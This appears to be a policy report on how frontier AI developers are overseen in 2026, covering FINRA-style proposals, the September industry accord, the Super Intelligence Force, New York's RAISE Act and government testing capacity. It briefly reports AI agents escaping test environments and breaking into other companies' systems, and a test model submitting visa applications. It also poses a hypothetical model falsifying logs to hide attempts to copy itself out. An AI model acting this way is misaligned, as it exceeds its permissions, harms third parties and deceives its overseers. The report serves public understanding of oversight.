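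| | Lawfare article, April | Google DeepMind chief's essay, 14 July | Plan Bessent helped develop, 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A new federal agency | Federal oversight, with no agency named | SEC |
| Funding | Fees from developers | Mostly from industry | Unclear |
| Board | One seat per developer, plus independent directors | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
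| Testing | By the private body or outside auditors | Developed with the developers at first, later independently and kept from them | Unclear |
| When taking part becomes compulsory | From the start, by act of Congress | After a voluntary period | Not reported |

Hassabis gave no date for making review compulsory and did not say who would decide when the tests were ready. A developer that feared failing them would have an interest in saying they were not. Thomas's version avoids this problem but cannot start until Congress acts. In a second article, on 30 July, Thomas suggested that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that was exempt from antitrust law. Federal departments could then choose to buy only from developers that followed the agreed standards.

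The choice of the SEC is harder to defend. It has more experience than any other agency in supervising self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model can attack networks or help make biological weapons. Its independence also counts for little since the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, after which presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI and rely on the private body's board for independence, since the president could not remove its members. Thomas also rejects the Treasury as too remote from the technology. Bessent's plan would have put developers under a financial regulator too, but not under the Treasury, his own department.

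### Paying for the tests

FINRA's critics have long worried about the influence of the firms that fund it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding for AI tests with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

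A bond seller that disliked a rating could take its business to another agency. A developer could not do this under a single compulsory body, so the comparison applies best to the voluntary period that Hassabis proposed, when an unhappy developer could leave. A compulsory body would still have reason to avoid offending its members, because it might have only a dozen, each paying a large share of its costs. FINRA has 3,000 member firms and depends much less on any one of them.

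Thomas's July article proposes two remedies. The first is a board with two or three more independent governors than industry governors, where each new independent governor needs majority support from both groups. The second is a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would reduce the influence of a developer such as Anthropic, but Google, which both sells computing power and develops frontier models, would still pay it directly. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a stricter separation, in which industry could fund shared testing equipment but only outside money could be used to define what counts as safe.

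Large developers might also use the body to keep out competitors. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Thomas replies that anyone who can afford the billions of dollars needed to train a frontier model can afford to comply. That is convincing for a well-funded newcomer, but not for a small company that wants to adapt someone else's open model. Under Thomas's July design, such a company could deploy only models on an approved register and would have to attest that it had not weakened their safeguards.

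### Secret results and unsettled tests

Unlike a FINRA examiner, who reads trading records, an examiner of frontier models might discover a new way to shut down a power grid. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that too much secrecy would turn the body into an arm of the intelligence services without the safeguards that apply to them. But if examiners avoided the most sensitive tests, another government might discover a model's dangerous ability first.

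Hassabis proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security. This would keep the results among people with security clearances, but the board might then approve or block a model on evidence that most of its members could not read.

Foreign governments have less reason to accept the results. The European Union already has the AI Office, and Britain has the AI Security Institute, so neither needs an American body funded by American companies to vouch for American models. Hassabis hopes the US system will become a starting point for international standards. A Google white paper that Thomas cites suggests a more modest arrangement, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the others' approvals. That would suit countries with strong testing institutes, but it would do little for countries without frontier developers,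 which might still want to check the models they import.

Finding qualified testers is difficult everywhere because most work for developers. A private body could compete for them. Thomas puts the annual cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million, more than any civil service pay scale allows. Compulsory membership would also guarantee the body access to the models. Developers now grant that access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

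Measurement is a harder problem, because neither money nor legal authority solves it. FINRA can compare a broker's conduct with a written rule, but there is no agreed test of how dangerous a frontier model is. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, that testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate describes a system at one moment, though the developer may keep changing it. Hassabis would replace outdated tests every few months and keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train models to pass. This would deal with the first problem and perhaps part of the third. A regulator would still have to decide how high a score should stop a release, the decision that matters most to both the developer and the public.

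### Can a private body block a model?

The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to a private organisation. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a brokerage firm challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it through a fast procedure. In a preliminary ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An essay from the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, treats the ruling as a warning for AI. A private body's decision to keep a model off the market could cost a company billions of dollars, and courts would probably want a government agency to have the final word.

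That review takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons for having a private body. Suppose testers find on the 29th day that a model can break into hospital networks. If the body has to wait for the SEC before stopping the release, the developer may lawfully launch the model in the meantime. Congress could require that a model stay unreleased during a short review. A court may well accept that more readily than an expulsion, since a brief delay to one product does not close the company. The Cato Institute essay likewise suggests fixed deadlines, and rules on whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

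The history of FINRA suggests that the government's role would grow. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after gaps had appeared in self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC much more power over private rules and discipline. An AI body that began as a private group of experts might therefore end up close to a government agency, with similar delays.

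Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how the government must choose officials who exercise executive power, and nobody chooses FINRA's examiners and rule-writers that way. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which had made the same argument in a court brief. This claim is much broader than the ruling in *Alpine*. If the courts accepted it, Congress would have to rebuild the system for overseeing brokers before copying that system for AI.

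The Cato essay's alternative is to create several smaller private bodies, each under an agency with expertise in the subject. One for cyberattacks could answer to CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum tests for all of them. The government would keep the power to block a release. This plan comes closest to extending the existing system of sectoral regulators to AI developers.

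It also has that system's weaknesses. CISA was already short of staff, and the health department had a weak record of checking hospitals' security. One frontier model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer might have to deal with several bodies at once, or might try to describe the model so that it fell under the most lenient one. The essay acknowledges this danger of "forum shopping" and relies on the minimum tests to contain it.

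### Anthropic's aviation-style regulator

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Axios, this agency could block a model immediately. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's, and the evaluator it proposed could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

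Anthropic's June framework (2026) was less definite than the aviation comparison implies. It recommended rules for developers that used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to bring in an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

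Anthropic set out several options for giving an agency power to block a model. The agency could impose fines, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Congress could instead require the agency to seek these measures from a court, which could issue temporary orders when a catastrophe was imminent. The agency might also have to base its action on specified failures, such as an inadequate independent evaluation, rather than its own view of the risk. The June export controls gave developers a clear reason to want such limits.

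Private evaluators would do much of the early testing under both the aviation and FINRA models, but the models differ in who writes the rules and who decides close cases. Anthropic would give those tasks to officials and, under some options, judges, while a FINRA-style body would give them first to a board that included industry members. This difference did not divide the companies, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called Hassabis's framework "excellent".

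### The accord of 29 September

No FINRA-style body for AI appears to have opened by early December. The White House first produced a one-page voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, after AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems that summer. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

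The agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The agreement sets no penalties or timetable, but refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who had helped stop the executive order in May, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

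The accord resembles FINRA only in relying on the industry. FINRA's members cannot stay in business if they leave, its staff examine them, and the SEC can overrule it. A developer that breaks the accord faces no such controls. If competition pushes developers to cut their testing, as Thomas argues, a promise without a penalty will not change their incentives much, although the risk of public embarrassment may deter them somewhat while the signing is recent.

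### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the SEC during Trump's first term. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and Wiles and is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Fortune, 2026).

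The Force has no statutory authority and no budget. It cannot examine a developer or block a model, so it depends on the powers its members hold in their own jobs. Ferguson's powers at the FTC are the clearest example. The commission was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, over agents that had escaped their test environments. Stan reported that it was expected to issue formal demands within weeks. Ferguson had also been present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord.

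At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also describes how the leaders divided the work. Michael is to build a system for developers to give early warning of break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, are to run a working group on the September accord.

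That week the Force's leaders told developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported on 19 October that the Force was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly good reviews in Washington. The Force does not appear to have announced a plan for a permanent regulator by early December, when it still had more than half of its 120 days left.

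### Congress and the midterms

Creating a body with compulsory powers over developers requires an act of Congress, and the members working on AI had not agreed on who should be in charge. By mid-September they had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had first proposed a licensing body, then evaluations by the Department of Energy. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on their AI bill.

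In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its first supporters. It would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In his statement on the bill, Obernolte stressed clear national rules but named no agency to enforce them. A uniform national standard could displace state laws such as New York's, which puts AI developers under the state's financial regulator.

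At least one senator, the Republican Dave McCormick, supported the FINRA idea, according to Morgan. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that even after the summer's incidents, members of Congress were far from a consensus and Trump still opposed regulation.

The November midterm elections changed the outlook for a law but gave no regulator any new power. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, said AI had been a major campaign issue across the country. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. By December, members of both parties had formed an AI caucus. Public support for guardrails does not settle whether the SEC, the Department of Commerce or a new agency should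 enforce them. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Did the Treasury lose the lead?

Between July and October, the Treasury lost the lead on relations with AI developers. In July Bessent was shaping the most important plan for regulating them, but by October he was one member of a group that another official chaired. Cairncross, whom Bessent had outmanoeuvred in the spring, was helping to run the work on the accord, and the Pentagon's technology chief was building the system for reporting incidents.

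The Treasury kept responsibility for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and Trump's June order still gave it a role in designing the tests for frontier models. A task force without legal authority cannot take those duties away, though the president could. Bessent's influence over developers was easier to replace, because it had rested mostly on meetings and his standing with the president.

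Baumgartner and Jones's account of agendas fits the change. In April, people saw AI as a danger to bank accounts, which favoured the Treasury. By the autumn, the best-known incidents involved AI agents that their own developers had failed to contain, which sounds less like a financial problem. Yet the director of national intelligence has no more authority over private companies than the treasury secretary does, and no obvious claim to supervise their testing. Trump may have just chosen an official he trusted, much as his confidence in Bessent had helped the Treasury in the spring.

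The claim that finance ends up in charge holds for banks and, so far, for the repair of software flaws, but not for federal oversight of frontier model developers. The July plan took its design from financial regulation, and nobody had adopted it by December. It could still return, because Clayton, the chairman, used to supervise FINRA, knows how such a body works, and has until February to make a recommendation.

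## December 2025 to January 2027: New York puts AI developers under its financial regulator

New York has already done at the state level roughly what Bessent's July plan proposed for the country. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, direct authority over the companies that train frontier models. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, DFS will begin receiving safety reports from these developers, even those that have never sold anything to a bank.

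### How the job went to DFS

The bill that state legislators passed in June 2025 gave DFS no role. It required developers to send their safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and the attorney general, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In a memorandum, she objected that its broad duties were not specific enough and wrote that legislators had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act closer to California's law and put a new oversight office in DFS.

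Under the amended text, on the New York State Senate's website, the office is part of DFS and reports to the department's head, the superintendent. The state calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and also wants it to work on online safety. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, acting superintendent Kaitlin Asrow (2026) called DIGIT a "stand-alone office supported by DFS", which suggests more independence than the Act gives it.

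Officials explained the choice only briefly, saying it built on the department's experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025). Asrow added that DFS had already helped shape the responsible use of AI in finance. Neither reason depends on the department's existing legal powers, and legislators had to write new powers to cover AI developers. Funding may also have mattered, though officials did not mention it. DFS testified that charges on regulated firms pay for all of its work, so a new office there need not cost taxpayers anything.

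### Who has to register

The Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the threshold Anthropic proposed in June. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer with users there cannot avoid it by keeping its engineers in California. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

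To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and DIGIT publishes a list of developers that have filed. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and companies have until 1 January to register.

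The Act does not let DIGIT refuse to register a developer because its models are dangerous, even though registration resembles a licence. A company can register by filling in the form and paying, however careless it is.

### What developers must publish and report

Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework at least once a year and has 30 days to publish and justify any important change. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years.

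Large developers also send DIGIT confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that these summaries would have been relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

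All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. Tampering with or theft of model weights, and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. Deception by a model to escape its developer's controls or monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

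This leaves out much of the danger that brought finance officials into AI policy. If a criminal directs a frontier model to break into a New York bank, the developer probably does not have to report it to DIGIT, because a human is in charge. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived the company, since the incident is not known to have injured anyone and began in a test of hacking ability.

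### A critical incident on a Monday

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use to write software has been falsifying its activity logs to hide attempts to copy itself to outside computers. No test had prompted this behaviour, and the company's safety team concludes that it makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

In New York the company must report to DIGIT within 72 hours, by 10 a.m. on Thursday 14 January. The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company cannot safely extend the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion that an incident has occurred, because the 72 hours can also start once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. It may amend the report if it learns more later.

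California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classes the same event as a critical safety incident and gives the company 15 days, until Tuesday 26 January, to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the model's behaviour also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, by the morning of Tuesday 12 January.

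New York therefore gets the ordinary report up to 12 days before California. DIGIT must review it, withhold it from the public and consider passing it to the attorney general. But the Act does not let DIGIT order the developer to switch off the model or to admit an inspector to check whether the copying has stopped.

### Powers, fines and staff

The biggest difference from bank supervision is that the Act provides no authority to examine developers. It also provides no power to subpoena documents. DIGIT can write rules, and may consider requiring developers to provide more information after an incident or to submit their frameworks, which they otherwise only have to publish. Such rules could bring in many more documents, but they would be a weak legal basis for bank-style examinations.

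After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that its registration is missing or contains false information, and collect any unpaid share of costs. For more serious violations, the attorney general has to sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill as first signed allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the Act counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer 3%. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to.

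On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also provide technical expertise for investigations across James's office. James can subpoena records under other state laws when investigating persistent fraud or illegality in business. A developer that misleads the public about its safety work therefore faces more risk from James than from the financial regulator.

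DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, started as deputy director in September. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DFS specialists in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the governor promised more staff in the following weeks and months (WRFA, 2026, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

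DFS divides the full cost of running the scheme among large developers in proportional shares, much as it charges banks and insurers. Only a few developers are likely to register, so each may pay a large share. But they will have less influence than members of a FINRA-style body would, because they get no board seats and cannot withdraw their money.

### The choices in California and Illinois

California and New York require almost the same documents from developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds the required frameworks and release reports identical. The states differ more in which body receives reports and what it can do.

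California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. It has a 24-hour warning centre and close contacts with police and fire services, and it includes the state's cybersecurity centre. It is a better place to call than a financial regulator when someone is using a model to attack a hospital. But the office has little experience of supervising companies over many years, and SB 53 gives it no general power to write rules for developers. The law also doesn't require developers to register or pay for oversight. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a separate system of independent safety audits.

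DFS has the opposite strengths. Its staff are used to reading a company's account of its own risks, noticing what is missing and asking again the next year. It also belongs to a network of state financial regulators that exchange confidential records. Narayan proposes using one of the network's platforms to share AI safety reports between states. The Act would allow this, since DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion.

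Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit by private auditors from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Auditors could examine a developer's internal operations, which DIGIT has no stated power to do. Their value will depend on their access and on who chooses and pays them, for the reasons critics of industry-funded testing gave in the debate over a national regulator.

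### The record on bank cybersecurity

DFS's best claim to the job is Part 500, a cybersecurity regulation that has applied since 2017 to the banks, insurers and other financial companies the department licenses. A covered company must assess its cyber risks, appoint a security chief, test its defences, encrypt sensitive data and control who can log in. It must tell DFS about serious incidents within 72 hours and certify every year that it complies, or admit that it does not. Asrow calls Part 500 the first regulation of its kind in the country. The last of a set of stricter amendments took effect in November 2025.

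The department has enforced these rules. In January 2025 PayPal agreed to pay $2 million after it changed its systems to make tax forms available to more customers and, in doing so, exposed Social Security numbers to criminals. DFS found that the company had not properly trained the staff who made the change and had not required a second login check, which would have made the theft harder.

DFS has also applied the regulation to AI, issuing guidance in 2024 on the cyber risks that AI creates for financial companies. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the department more recently told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model may be reason enough to update their risk assessments. If a criminal used a frontier model to break into a New York bank, DFS would hear about it from the bank, even if the developer had no duty to report.

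### Does the experience carry over?

Some of it probably does. Both laws start from a company's own risk assessment, require it to follow its own plan, and set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Protecting model weights from theft is also similar to protecting customer data. DFS has taken on an unfamiliar technology before, too. It licenses virtual currency companies, and Asrow, who ran that work before becoming acting superintendent, told legislators that the team had tripled in size and collected more than $200 million through enforcement.

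The PayPal case also illustrates the main objection. DFS could identify the missing login check because security specialists broadly agree on how a company should protect an account. They have not yet agreed on a standard for frontier models. The Act lets each developer set its own thresholds for danger and penalises it for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one. An examiner trained to inspect banks may notice the vagueness but will struggle to say what the threshold should have been.

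The Act's supporters see this problem too. At the end of October State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill that would have state-licensed independent examiners check developers' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said these examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers to stop companies from "being able to run circles around them", according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill, which has not passed, would also cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion over three years but have little revenue, and let DIGIT limit developers' use of computing power when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

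DFS needs enough staff as well as experience. Adrienne Harris, Asrow's predecessor, told legislators in 2023 that DFS had operated at "a skeletal level" from its creation in 2011 until the state first funded it fully in the 2023 fiscal year. Proportional charges on developers make a similar shortage at DIGIT less likely, provided the state lets it spend what it needs.

### The threat from Washington

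In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the Act, President Trump issued an executive order against what his administration considers excessive state regulation of AI. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also put some federal broadband money at risk for states that keep such laws, according to Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*. A president cannot repeal a state law, although StateScoop describes the order as a ban on enforcing state AI laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, and advises companies to assume that the New York and California laws apply in full.

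The administration had not softened its position by September, when a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States" should not set national policy. But the task force does not appear to have sued over the RAISE Act by early December. In Congress, the Great American AI Act, which state lawmakers opposed in June because it would override their laws, was still a discussion draft in mid-November. Congress has almost no time left to pass such a law before 1 January, so the RAISE Act will very probably take effect on schedule unless a court blocks it.

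After that the risk grows, because a new Congress could override state rules as part of a national AI law. New York's legislators prepared for a milder case, in which Washington adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the state's. DIGIT can then let developers follow the federal rules instead, as long as they send it a copy of each report. If a federal law overrode the RAISE Act completely, DIGIT would lose even those copies. Such a law would probably leave Part 500 in place, because those rules bind financial companies, and DFS would again have to learn about frontier models from the banks and insurers that use them or suffer attacks from them.

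## Who has the skills to judge a frontier model in late 2026

New York's financial regulator is hiring specialists to read AI developers' safety plans, a job it has never done before. In 2026 the US Treasury, the banking agencies and the energy regulators also took on unfamiliar AI work. This work requires what is loosely called "AI expertise", which covers three different skills.

Testers measure what a model can do by giving it hard tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and recording how often it succeeds. They have to get the model's best performance, because a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones. According to the think tank IFP, they also read hundreds of pages of the model's working to check whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the task was flawed.

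Testers judge a developer's safeguards by attacking them. Someone then has to decide how many harmful requests a good system may let through and how many harmless ones it may block. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the Department of Commerce's testing centre, thought highly of the same Fable 5 safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got past. So a favourable expert verdict did not settle whether the model should stay on the market.

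Judging whether a bank or utility uses a model safely requires more knowledge of the business than of the model. An examiner needs to know what the system can reach, who can stop it, and how payments or power would continue without it. A bank can use a dangerous model safely, for example to hunt for flaws in an isolated copy of its network, or use a fairly weak model recklessly by letting it approve payments on its own.

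| Task in 2026 | Who leads | Skill it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of new models' hacking ability | NSA, Treasury and CISA | Testing models |
| Confirming software flaws through Gold Eagle | Treasury | Software security, which model testers also need |
| Deciding whether a jailbreak justifies export controls | Department of Commerce | Judging safeguards |
| Early warning of jailbreaks and break-ins | The Pentagon's technology chief | Judging safeguards |
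| Reading developers' safety frameworks | New York's financial regulator | Judging safeguards |
| Examining banks' use of AI | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | Judging use |
| Auditing AI tools on grid networks | FERC and NERC | Judging use |

Finance and energy regulators have decades of practice at judging how firms use technology. The other two skills are much rarer in government.

### The American testing centre

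Within the US government, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the longest public record of testing frontier models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By the end of September 2026, its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In May CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow for classified work. OpenAI and Anthropic also have voluntary agreements,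 so CSIS saw the June order's testing framework as largely extending existing practice to more agencies.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by counting part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. Representative Jay Obernolte wanted close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A NIST budget plan would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. That is close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version that runs only basic evaluations.

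The centre is also short of people and stable leadership. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists six small teams, including one for cyber, none of which was hiring. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Other agencies may also find it harder to learn from CAISI's work. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. ABC News reported in November that publication had stopped, and that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of the White House's own offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more money.

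Good testing does not guarantee influence either. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce blocked it by letter in June, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people close to the president, including Bessent. Commerce is CAISI's parent department, so putting testers and decision-makers in the same department did not ensure that test results shaped the decision.

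### The NSA and CISA

The NSA has the strongest claim to judge a model's hacking ability, because breaking into foreign networks is part of its job. But its budget and staff numbers are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many people it can spare for testing AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the agency has largely escaped steep cuts but lost leaders in a politically motivated purge in 2025.

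CISA's losses are much better documented. In 2025 an employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had lost about 1,000 people and was down to around 2,200. Utility Dive later reported at least 998 resignations, layoffs and transfers, including 65 forced moves to other agencies. Nearly all of its senior officials had left by the end of May 2025, according to an internal memo described in Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025).

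In January 2026, CISA's acting director said that "we have the staff that we need". In March, a new acting director announced plans to hire more than 300 people. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin told Congress in June that rebuilding would take about a year, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a permanent director. Yet the administration's 2027 budget would abolish nearly 900 more posts, according to a letter from House Democrats asking federal auditors to examine the damage, published in August (Office of Representative Walkinshaw, 2026). Some of those posts may already be vacant, but if all are filled, the cuts would leave CISA with about 1,600 people even after the new hiring, half as many as at the start of 2025.

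CISA still knows a lot about handling software flaws, which is why Gold Eagle relies on its systems. Designing tests for frontier models is newer work, and the agency got access to Mythos late.

### What Britain's institute learned about Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, access to models before release, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its senior researchers include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to IFP, the US government would need to spend $850 million a year on testing to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

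AISI's evaluation of Mythos in April had two parts. One used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers sorted the exercises into four levels of difficulty and averaged five attempts by Mythos at each. On expert exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. On the much easier "apprentice" exercises it passed 85%, but several rival models did about as well, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

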